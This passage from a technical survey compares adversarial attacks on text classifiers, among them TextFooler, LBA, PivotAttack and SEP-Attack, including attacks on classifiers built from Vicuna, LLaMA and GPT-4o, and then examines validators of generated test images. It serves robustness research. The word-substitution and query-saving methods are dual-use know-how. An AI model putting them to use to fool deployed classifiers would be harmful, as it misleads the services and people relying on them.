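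The gap was much wider for photographs of faces, where the goal was to change the classifier's prediction of an attribute such as a smile or glasses. HyNeA succeeded in every attempt, GIFTbench in 47% and Mimicry in 1%. Mimicry needs a second class to mix in, and its generator had no separate class for "not smiling".

People judged only the ImageNet images. They saw the original class in 79% of the judgements for HyNeA, 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. There were only 20 usable responses, and agreement among the assessors was modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement). HyNeA's result is based on 20 images and GIFTbench's on four, because GIFTbench covered only two of the ten classes. The form also named the class and asked whether it was present, which probably makes a "yes" more likely than asking people to name the object themselves. For the faces, and for the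 street scenes used to test an object detector, Weissl and colleagues relied on automatic measures of image similarity and realism.

HyNeA's good result for label preservation is plausible because its objective penalises every pixel that differs from the first image. The same penalty discourages the large changes in pose and shape that testers adopted generative models to produce. In this respect HyNeA is closer to a gradient attack than GIFTbench is, although the diffusion model still has to produce the final image.

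## Searching over words and characters

A search over pixels can make one value slightly brighter and check whether the margin falls, but text has no step this small. Changing one letter of "good" gives another word, such as "food" or "gold", or a misspelling, and no word lies halfway between "good" and "decent". A text generator therefore can't use the binary search along a line that image methods use to approach the decision boundary. It has to choose replacements from a list, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

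Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a Python library that builds every text attack from four parts:

- The goal function decides whether an attack has succeeded, for instance because the predicted label is wrong.
- The transformation proposes changes, such as synonyms or misspellings.
- The constraints reject proposals that stray too far from the seed, for example because the part of speech differs or a similarity score is too low.
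- The search method decides which of the remaining proposals to try and which to keep.

In one example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" changes a sentiment classifier's output from 99% positive to 100% negative. The library rebuilds 16 published attacks from shared parts. Several of them use the same search method and differ only in the changes they allow, so splitting attacks into parts helps show which part of a new attack is responsible for its results.

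### Forty-three queries for a 12-word review

Suppose the seed is "The plot is thin but the actors give a truly wonderful performance", and a score-based generator wants to flip its label from "positive" to "negative". One query gives the starting confidence in "positive", say 0.92. To find out which words matter, the generator deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier again. That takes 12 more queries, which might include these results:

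| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance (drop from 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| performance | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| truly | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| thin | 0.97 | −0.05 |

The generator starts with "wonderful" and tries ten substitutes. The best one, "marvellous", lowers the confidence to 0.74, so the generator keeps it. Ten substitutes for "performance" bring the confidence down to 0.58, and ten for "truly" bring it to 0.47, which flips the label. The search takes 1 + 12 + 30 = 43 queries. If each of the 12 words had ten substitutes, there would be about 3.1 trillion possible changed texts.

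This saving depends on the assumption that the ranking stays accurate as the search changes words. The ranking measures each word's importance in the original text, but a word's effect can change once its neighbours have changed.

### TextFooler's greedy replacement

The example is a simplified version of TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). After ranking the words, TextFooler removes stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. For each remaining word, it looks up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in a set of word vectors made for finding synonyms. It drops neighbours that have a different part of speech or that make the whole sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. This filtering doesn't require any queries to the classifier.

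TextFooler then queries the classifier on every candidate that is left. If any of them flips the label, it returns the one most similar to the seed. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word. (The paper's text compares each candidate with the original sentence, but its pseudocode uses the current, partly changed one. In the second version, several small losses of similarity can add up unnoticed.)

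TextFooler's targets included BERT, a transformer with 110 million weights. On MR, a set of film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review. On IMDb reviews, which average 215 words, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries per review.

For short texts, most of these queries go into testing substitutes. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes fewer queries by recording how much each substitute lowered the classifier's confidence in earlier texts. When a word recurs, the tool takes the substitute at the 30% mark of the ranking as a reference and tries only those that a statistical test finds significantly better. Against BERT, this cut the average number of queries from 145 to 86 on MR and from 694 to 502 on IMDb. BERT's accuracy under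 attack was one point higher than with TextFooler on MR and half a point higher on IMDb. The records help most when a tester has thousands of texts, because they are empty at the start.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

TextFooler uses the same neighbours for a word in every sentence. A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words around it, so its proposals usually fit the context. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu et al., 2022) describes three generators that use such a model. BERT-Attack finds the vulnerable words and takes substitutes from BERT's predictions. BAE can also insert a new word. CLARE, which uses the related model RoBERTa, adds a third operation that merges two adjacent words into one. With three operations at each position, a 12-word review offers 36 places for a new word.

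A word that fits the context may still reverse the meaning. In "The food was ___", both "great" and "awful" are likely predictions. So besides requiring that the language model assign the word a probability above 0.005, CLARE requires that the changed text's similarity to the seed be above 0.7.

Liu and Yu's own tool, PDBS, takes its proposals from the same three operations but searches differently. It lowers the margin instead of the confidence in the correct class, and it keeps the ten best texts after each round instead of one. The test on MNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, gave these success rates against BERT:

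| Generator | Source of substitutes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word vectors | 59.8% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 82.7% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 88.1% |
| PDBS | masked language model | 98.3% |

When PDBS used the plain confidence instead of the margin, its success rate fell to 82.0%. With only two classes the choice makes no difference, because lowering one confidence raises the other by the same amount. The comparison doesn't include the number of queries. Keeping ten texts multiplies that number, so it is unclear how many more queries the extra success requires.

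A language model can also rewrite a whole sentence, and one was used this way to produce variants for the safeNLP verification benchmark. A generator would then choose among whole paraphrases, so ranking individual words would no longer help.

### Misspellings

Attacks that edit characters don't need a list of synonyms. Morris and colleagues' library includes DeepWordBug, which inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps characters in the most important words. It limits the edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. TextBugger makes the same kinds of edits but constrains sentence similarity instead. A third attack, by Pruthi and colleagues, also replaces characters with ones from neighbouring keys. It does not edit short words, and it limits the number of misspelled words.

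The word "wonderful" has eight possible swaps of neighbouring letters and nine possible deletions of a single letter, so these two edits alone give 17 candidates. Most people can easily read "wondreful". A classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats it as an unknown word, so the misspelling has much the same effect as deleting "wonderful", the effect that the importance ranking measured. Newer models split the misspelled word into pieces that rarely appeared together in their training data.

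Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on an LSTM that classified sentences from film reviews with 77.3% accuracy. DeepWordBug reduced its accuracy to 23.5%, Pruthi's attack to 59.0%, BAE to 25.5% and TextFooler to 2.2%. These attacks allow different changes to the text, so the figures can't be used to rank their search methods. Long training on DeepWordBug's misspellings raised the accuracy under DeepWordBug to 44.7%. Accuracy under Pruthi's attack was almost unchanged at 58.3%, so learning to handle one mix of typing errors didn't help with a similar one.

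### Beam, genetic and particle-swarm search

Ranking the words fixes in advance the order in which they are replaced. Plain greedy search instead tries every substitute at every position in each round and keeps the best single change. If each of the review's 12 words has ten substitutes, three rounds take 120 + 110 + 100 = 330 queries. Beam search keeps several texts after each round, which helps when the best first change does not lead to an adversarial text. With a beam of eight, the same three rounds take as many as 120 + 880 + 800 = 1,800 queries.

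The population methods resemble those for images. A genetic algorithm creates a child by combining words from two parent texts, then replaces the word at a random position with the best substitute. Particle-swarm optimization changes each text at random and mixes it with the best version of that text so far and the best text in the population.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods while holding the allowed changes and constraints fixed. The table shows results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Yelp consists of restaurant and business reviews, which are much longer than the texts in MR. The query counts are averages per successful attack, with no upper limit on queries.

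| Search method | Yelp, success | Yelp, queries | MR, success | MR, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Beam search (8 texts) | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

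Yoo and colleagues recommended beam search for short texts and word ranking for long ones, where the number of queries for greedy and beam search grows with the square of the length. But ranking the words by deletion was hardly better than a random order here and used about twice as many queries. It helped more with HowNet, a database that links words sharing basic units of meaning, where it succeeded on 91.9% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 72.3% for random order.

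The source of the substitutes mattered more than the search method. On Yelp, the same ranking method succeeded on 33.7% of reviews with synonyms from word vectors, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. A new search method can therefore seem far better than an old one just because its word list is longer or its constraints are looser. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it used only BERT and an LSTM and gave the generators the output scores. More recent work focuses on hard labels and small query budgets.

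### Flipping the label first and repairing the text afterwards

With hard-label access, the deletion test on the 12-word review would return "positive" 12 times, which wouldn't show which word matters. Most hard-label methods therefore start from an input that is already misclassified, as Boundary Attack does for images. They find one by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label flips, then use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the seed.

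Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that earlier methods make this repair too greedily. Once such a method has settled one word, it moves on and never reconsiders it. LBA can return to any changed word at any time. After the random start, it repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the changed positions at random and insert a random synonym there.
2. Score the new text by multiplying two numbers. The first is higher for positions that often appeared in earlier label flips. The second measures quality, with half its weight on how few words differ from the seed and the rest on similarity, grammar and fluency.
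3. Accept or reject the text at random, with better odds for higher scores. Leaving aside a correction for similarity and a tuning constant, a text that scores 0.16 when the current one scores 0.20 has an 80% chance.
4. Query the classifier only if the text was accepted. If the label is wrong, restore as many original words as possible.

The third step comes from a statistical sampling method called Metropolis–Hastings. Rejected texts cost no queries, which is where LBA saves most. (As printed, the fluency term increases with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, so it would reward clumsy wording. This is presumably a sign error.)

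Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, "tiny", "tight" and "moderate", based on how many queries TextFooler typically needs. They compared LBA with four other hard-label methods. HLA uses a genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate gradients in the space of word vectors, and HQA-Attack estimates a useful direction of change for each word. All five start with the same random procedure, so they have the same success rate at each budget and differ only in how well they repair the text. The table gives the percentage of words changed in attacks on BERT for the tiny and moderate budgets. AG consists of news items in four categories.

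| Dataset and queries | Success, all five | HLA | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 90.7% | 31.0 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 25.2 | 14.0 |
| MR, 150 | 94.6% | 24.1 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 12.1 |
| AG, 100 | 78.0% | 39.3 | 25.4 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 14.3 |
| AG, 300 | 87.7% | 29.0 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| Yelp, 200 | 97.1% | 34.2 | 17.2 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
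| Yelp, 600 | 99.6% | 20.2 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 6.6 |
| IMDb, 400 | 87.3% | 22.9 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 4.2 |
| IMDb, 1,000 | 93.3% | 18.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 3.7 |

LBA ranks first in every case, but the order of the other methods depends on the query budget. On MR and AG, TextHoaxer is second with a small budget and fourth with a moderate one, while HQA-Attack rises from fourth to second. On the longer Yelp and IMDb reviews, TextHoaxer stays second, perhaps because even the moderate budget is small for texts of that length.

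LBA's lead also shrinks as the number of queries grows. On MR, the average similarity between its texts and their seeds was 0.848 at 50 queries, compared with 0.794 for TextHoaxer. At 150 queries, LBA and HQA-Attack were nearly equal, at 0.8741 and 0.8735. The change is clearest for an LSTM on IMDb, where LBA changed 2.0% of the words with 400 queries and the next best method changed 9.0%. With 1,000 queries, the figures were 1.9% and 2.2%. As with DPAttack for images, the advantage matters mainly to testers who must limit their queries.

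With 50 queries on MR, TextFooler flipped only 13.7% of BERT's labels, compared with 90.7% for the hard-label methods, even though TextFooler could see the scores. It uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words, and it keeps changes close to the seed from the start, while the hard-label methods can replace as many words as they need to flip the label. This freedom partly explains their high success rates, so the share of changed words is at least as important as the success rate. Neither figure measures whether people still read the same label in the repaired texts.

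### PivotAttack: starting from the seed

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, outwards from the original text. It looks for a small set of words, the pivot set, that is enough to keep the label unchanged. For example, the generator might keep "wonderful" in a review, mask other words at random, and get "positive" nine times out of ten. If it keeps "plot" instead, it might get "positive" only six times out of ten. "Wonderful" is then the better pivot, and the generator needs only the labels to make this comparison.

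PivotAttack first masks a few random selections of words and skips the text if the label seems too stable. Then it builds the pivot set one word at a time. In a real example, "great" alone did not keep the label unchanged often enough, but "great" and "character" together did. To save queries, PivotAttack compares candidate sets with a bandit algorithm, which concentrates its tests where the best choice is still in doubt. This stage may use up to 80% of the query budget. The tool then replaces the pivot words with close neighbours. The limit on the share of changed words starts at 10% and is looser while many queries remain.

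The bandit algorithm is guaranteed, with probability 1 − δ, to choose a set within ε of the best one. The experiments set δ to 0.85 and ε to 0.9, which guarantees only a 15% chance of being within 0.9 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. This guarantee is so weak that in practice the algorithm is a heuristic for distributing queries.

These are the results against BERT with 100 queries, next to those of the competitor with the highest success rate on each dataset. Yahoo contains questions on ten topics, Amazon contains product reviews, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews.

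| Dataset | PivotAttack, success | Words changed | Best competitor | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 1.0% | HyGloadAttack | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 1.9% | VIWHard | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| MR | 47.5% | 5.9% | HyGloadAttack | 41.3% | 5.7% |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 2.2% | HyGloadAttack | 16.3% | 3.3% |
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 6.4% | LimeAttack | 27.2% | 6.1% |

PivotAttack has a clear lead only on the two sets of short texts about films. On Yelp, its advantage is that it changes half as many words, roughly one per review. Similarity scores there are nearly equal, at 99.5% for PivotAttack and 99.3% or 99.4% for the five competitors in that comparison.

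Finding the right words also contributes less than expected. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words in attacks on an LSTM, the success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR. Random choices also did surprisingly well in the 2020 comparison.

### SEP-Attack: searching on other classifiers

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) moves the search to surrogate models and uses the target only to test the finished texts. To attack BERT, for example, it searches on ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network, all trained for the same task. It can read the scores of these four models and query them without limit.

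SEP-Attack combines the four margins into a weighted sum. No one knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the target, so it uses four deliberately different sets of weights. For each set, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting them and replaces them until 20% of the text has changed. It then undoes the least useful changes until only 15% of the text is changed. Ten rounds for each set of weights give 40 candidates. SEP-Attack ranks candidates higher if their close variants also have low margins, on the theory that a flip depending on one exact wording is less likely to carry over to the target. It sends the top ten to the target and succeeds if any flips the label.

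The table compares SEP-Attack's success rates with those of the best of six methods that query the target directly. SEP-Attack had 10 queries and the others had 100.

| Dataset | BERT, SEP-Attack | BERT, best other | LSTM, SEP-Attack | LSTM, best other | TextCNN, SEP-Attack | TextCNN, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
| AG | 58.8% | 40.5% | 63.2% | 50.7% | 63.7% | 49.2% |
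| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% | 93.6% | 61.4% | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| IMDb | 99.1% | 45.4% | 99.5% | 61.6% | 98.8% | 56.9% |

The gap is widest for long texts. An average IMDb review has more than 200 words, so a method such as TextFooler uses up its 100 queries before it has finished ranking them, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT was only 7.1%. SEP-Attack ranks the words using the surrogates instead, which is slow, at about four minutes per Yelp review.

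Adversarial texts made for one classifier often fail on another. In Lv and colleagues' tests, BERT correctly classified 91.3% of the Yelp reviews that had fooled a convolutional network. SEP-Attack probably does better partly because it searches on four models at once and partly because it keeps making changes up to the 15% limit. Most generators stop as soon as the label flips, so their texts end up just across the decision boundary. SEP-Attack's more elaborate steps add little. Choosing the ten texts without testing close variants lowered success on AG only from 58.8% to 58.4%.

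Liu and Xu's team also tested SEP-Attack against two commercial sentiment services, using 100 Yelp reviews. On Google's service, it succeeded on 75.3% of reviews, compared with 37.1% for the best competing method with 100 queries. On Alibaba's, the figures were 64.1% and 59.8%, a difference of about four reviews. They report no similarity scores, so it is unclear how much the attacks changed the reviews' meaning.

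The three papers' success rates are not comparable. All three tested LeapAttack against BERT on Yelp reviews. Its success rate was 97.1% in the LBA paper with 200 queries, but 31.7% in the SEP-Attack paper and 6.1% in the PivotAttack paper, both with 100. The papers also used different versions of BERT and different reviews, but a gap this large probably has more to do with how many words LeapAttack was allowed to change.

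### Classifiers built from large language models

A large language model can classify a text if prompted to choose one of a list of classes. Guo and colleagues attacked three such classifiers with the tiny budget of 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp. The table shows the results for LBA, with BERT for comparison.

| Target | MR, success | MR, words changed | Yelp, success | Yelp, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
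| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna (7 billion weights) | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion weights) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

On the short reviews, only GPT-4o was clearly harder to fool than BERT. On the long ones, success fell by 22 to 46 percentage points. GPT-4o kept its label on half of the Yelp reviews despite the random replacements, and where it did flip, LBA had to leave more than a fifth of the words changed. (The paper identifies the model by the name of a small text-to-speech version, presumably by mistake.)

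SEP-Attack's results show the same pattern. Its success rate on Yelp fell from 93.0% against BERT to 72.9% against Mistral 7B, 65.0% against Llama 3 8B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. On AG it fell from 58.8% to between 32% and 42%. Its surrogates were all much smaller models, so part of the drop may come from how little they resemble the targets. All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

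To test whether training helps a model resist attacks, Liang and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, both when it was given only a prompt ("zero-shot") and after it was fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task. The table gives its accuracy before the attack and PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries.

| Dataset | Zero-shot, accuracy | Zero-shot, success | Fine-tuned, accuracy | Fine-tuned, success |
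|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 89.0% | 16.1% | 98.3% | 3.9% |
| Yahoo | 23.7% | 93.5% | 64.0% | 46.2% |
| MR | 79.7% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 32.1% |
| Amazon | 88.5% | 21.8% | 97.1% | 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 85.3% | 52.6% | 95.8% | 29.6% |

Fine-tuning seems to make the model much more robust on every dataset, but part of this may be an artefact. The paper doesn't specify whether a text that the model already misclassified counts as a success. If it does, each success rate must be at least as high as the model's original error rate, and every reported rate is indeed higher. The zero-shot model misclassified 76.3% of the Yahoo questions before the attack, which would then account for most of the 93.5% success rate.

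On MR, removing the original errors in this way would leave flips on 30% of the correctly classified reviews for both versions of the model, so the benefit of fine-tuning would disappear. On Yelp, the benefit would shrink to the difference between 5.7% and 2.2%. The same doubt applies to the one-billion-weight Gemma 3. PivotAttack's zero-shot success rate on Yahoo was 88.7%, but Gemma's accuracy on the unchanged text was only 19.6%.

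## When is a generated image a valid test?

A label flip is evidence of an error only if the seed's label still fits the new image. Researchers check this in different ways, but they often call an image "valid" whichever check it passed.

### Four conditions behind one word

A paper that calls a test image valid may mean any of the following:

- The image lies within a set distance of an image with a known label. Sun and colleagues define a valid test this way for DeepConcolic.
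- The image resembles the classifier's training data.
- People can confidently assign it one of the task's classes, which is how Riccio and Tonella define a valid input.
- People still give it the seed's label.

An image that keeps its label is also recognisable. Apart from that, none of these conditions guarantees another. Most of the examples below come from Riccio and Tonella's study or from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). A dash means the study didn't measure the property.

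| Image | Near its seed | Like the training data | Recognisable | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7, moved one pixel to the right | no (L∞) | yes | yes | yes |
| Handwritten 3 that 20 changed pixels turn into a 5 | yes (L0) | – | yes | no |
| Handwritten 5 with faint noise on its black background | yes | no | yes | yes |
| House number 5 that a generative model turns into a 1 | – | yes | yes | no |
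| Patchwork of photographic textures showing no object | – | yes | no | no |

Realism is a separate question, because an edited photograph of a dog can be easy to recognise and still look completely unrealistic. When Weissl and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of ImageNet tests from 0 to 1, HyNeA's images averaged 0.75, GIFTbench's 0.44 and Mimicry's 0.39.

### New labels within the distance budget

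Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that alter what people see in it, without using a classifier. Their algorithm takes an MNIST digit, slightly rotates and shifts images of other digits, and picks the one closest to the original. For L0 distance, it then groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of them, which can be enough to turn an 8 into a 3. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the change.

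Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image chose the same new digit.

| Budget | Made by | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (successful images differ by 25.9 pixels on average) | algorithm | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | hand | 88% |

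Careless answers don't explain this, since everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits. The budgets are also common for MNIST. DeepConcolic's L∞ limit was 0.3, and its L0 limit of 100 pixels was almost four times the average change in the table. A distance check can't rule out that some of DeepConcolic's examples had lost their label, though it doesn't follow that a fifth or half of them had, because Tramèr and colleagues searched for such changes and DeepConcolic didn't.

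Proofs have the same weakness. One published classifier came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the MNIST test images correctly and keeps those labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the algorithm's 100 images for this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the wrong label for many of these images.

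Among the L0 images whose label had changed, an ordinary classifier matched the human label on 80%, while five classifiers designed to resist small changes matched it on only 27 to 58%. A test that reuses the seed's label would mark a classifier correct for giving the original digit and penalise it for recognising the new one.

Perturbation limits for photographs are usually much tighter, such as the 8/255 in the DeepSearch experiments. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. L2 distance has similar problems. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Covering up a small object adds little distance.

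A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one is unattainable because finding it would be as hard as solving the classification task. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image by choosing the nearest example.

### How DAIV and SelfOracle set their thresholds

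Two well-known automatic validators check whether an image resembles the classifier's training data. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on that data. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately, so the validators reject images with poor reconstructions. They use different criteria for what counts as poor.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced the method that later papers call DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation). Its decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel, from which DAIV calculates how probable the original image is. To set the threshold for accepting an image, DAIV needs a second dataset as a sample of invalid inputs. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as invalid inputs for MNIST, and CIFAR-10 photographs as invalid inputs for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.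 They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that are valid) and recall (the share of valid images that are accepted).

Suppose one threshold accepts 95 of 100 digits and 5 of 100 pictures of clothing. Precision and recall are both 95%, so the F-measure is 0.95. A looser threshold that accepts 99 digits and 20 pictures of clothing has a precision of 83%, a recall of 99% and an F-measure of 0.90, so DAIV would use the stricter one. In the experiments, the best thresholds reached F-measures of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.94 on SVHN. These figures show that DAIV can distinguish digits from clothing, but not how well it judges distorted digits, because neither dataset contains any. Generated tests are usually distorted digits.

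SelfOracle, originally a monitor for self-driving cars, needs no second dataset. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve, to the reconstruction errors of the training images. The tester chooses what share of normal images the validator may wrongly reject. If that share is 1%, the threshold is the error that 1% of the fitted curve exceeds, and images with larger errors are rejected. A lower share raises the threshold, so SelfOracle accepts more images.

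According to DAIV, 42% of the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic were invalid on average. DAIV rejected every test from DeepConcolic, even though they had passed DeepConcolic's distance check. The rejected tests raised neuron coverage. On one small MNIST network, the first 100 accepted tests from DeepXplore covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 rejected ones increased this to 80.8%.

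Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's objective to keep the search close to the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. But they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to accept or reject the tests, and no people looked at the images.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, a tool by Dunn and colleagues that alters values inside a GAN. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show the digit 5. For ImageNet, each tool except DeepJanus produced 20 images meant to show pizza.

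Two people judged each image, from a pool of 220 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For images meant to show digits, they chose a digit or answered that the image didn't show one. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, whatever the classifier had answered, another real object or no real object. The study discarded images on which the two people disagreed about validity, which happened for about a quarter of the SVHN images.

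The table gives percentages. "Label kept" refers only to images that people considered valid.

| Dataset | Generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | People accept | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
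| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

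(For DLFuzz on MNIST, the paper's more detailed counts give somewhat higher acceptance by both validators.)

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images. Images kept their label much less often, and on SVHN only 38% of the valid ones did. All the digits started from the same class, so the figures might differ for other digits, such as 8 or 1.

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. A validator is useful only if it rejects the right images. The two assessors agreed that 95 images were invalid. Thirty of these were from DeepJanus's set of house numbers, and both validators rejected almost all of that set. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle rejected none.

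The validators disagreed with people on most of DeepXplore's MNIST images. Both accepted all 18 images that people rejected. Of the 75 that people accepted, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so a little grey noise there makes an image unlike the training data, although people easily ignore it. The earlier figure of 42% invalid tests may therefore include many images that people would have recognised.

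### Sinvad's and DeepJanus's house numbers

Sinvad's SVHN images passed every automatic check, and people accepted 90% of them, but only 9% of the valid images still showed a 5. Sinvad's autoencoder could draw convincing house numbers, but the search often changed the digit along with the classifier's answer. The assessors agreed that 67 of the 100 images were valid, and at most about six of those still showed a 5. The classifier may well have labelled many of the other valid images correctly.

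No threshold on reconstruction quality can solve this, because the training data contains well-drawn 1s. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does badly because it doesn't keep latent values within the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations does limit its latent values, and 46% of its valid SVHN images kept their label, which is better but still poor for a method that relies on the label never changing.

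DeepJanus failed differently. Its redrawn house numbers are black and white and look nothing like the colour photographs in SVHN. DAIV rejected all 100 images and SelfOracle rejected 99, although people still recognised a digit in 61% of the images they agreed on. Only 9% of those recognisable digits were still fives, so most of the rejected images were useless as tests. But the validators rejected them for their appearance, which is irrelevant to whether the digit had changed.

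On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including images from Sinvad that people described as showing no real object. The autoencoders had learned textures and edges from such varied images that they could reconstruct almost anything. DAIV's second dataset, photographs of celebrities, shared many of these features, so it was poorly suited to setting the threshold. Dola and colleagues had already avoided CIFAR-10 as a training set because an autoencoder trained on it can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

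The pixel-based DLFuzz produced the most reliably recognisable images on all three datasets. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the approaches by creating new images with a generative model, filtering them, and using the images that pass as seeds for small pixel changes.

### Learning from the tester's own labels

A validator can also learn from examples of what a particular tester accepts. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) introduced HiL-TV, which compares each changed image with its original using 13 measures. Some measures compare pixels, and others compare the images' representations inside a trained network. A small classifier, such as a random forest, uses the 13 values to predict whether the change is acceptable.

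HiL-TV starts with a set of human-labelled pairs. It accepts every prediction with confidence above a chosen threshold, a person labels a random batch of the remaining pairs, and the model is retrained. These steps repeat until no pairs are left. This is active learning, in which labels are requested during training.

Ghobari and colleagues tested it on two datasets. One came from SmartInside AI, which looks for defects in power-grid equipment. The company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea, to find out whether its system would work in Canada. Two people checked the resulting images, and company experts then confirmed that a cracked insulator, for example, was still visibly cracked. The other dataset contained altered CIFAR-10 images, which counted as valid if people still answered the question "car or not?" the same way.

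With 25%, 50% or 75% of the images labelled by people, HiL-TV's accuracy averaged 97%. That was at least 12.9% better than two methods based on a single measure, one of them an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The labelling required depends on the dataset and the target:

| Dataset | Pairs | Valid | Labelled by people for 96% accuracy | For 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
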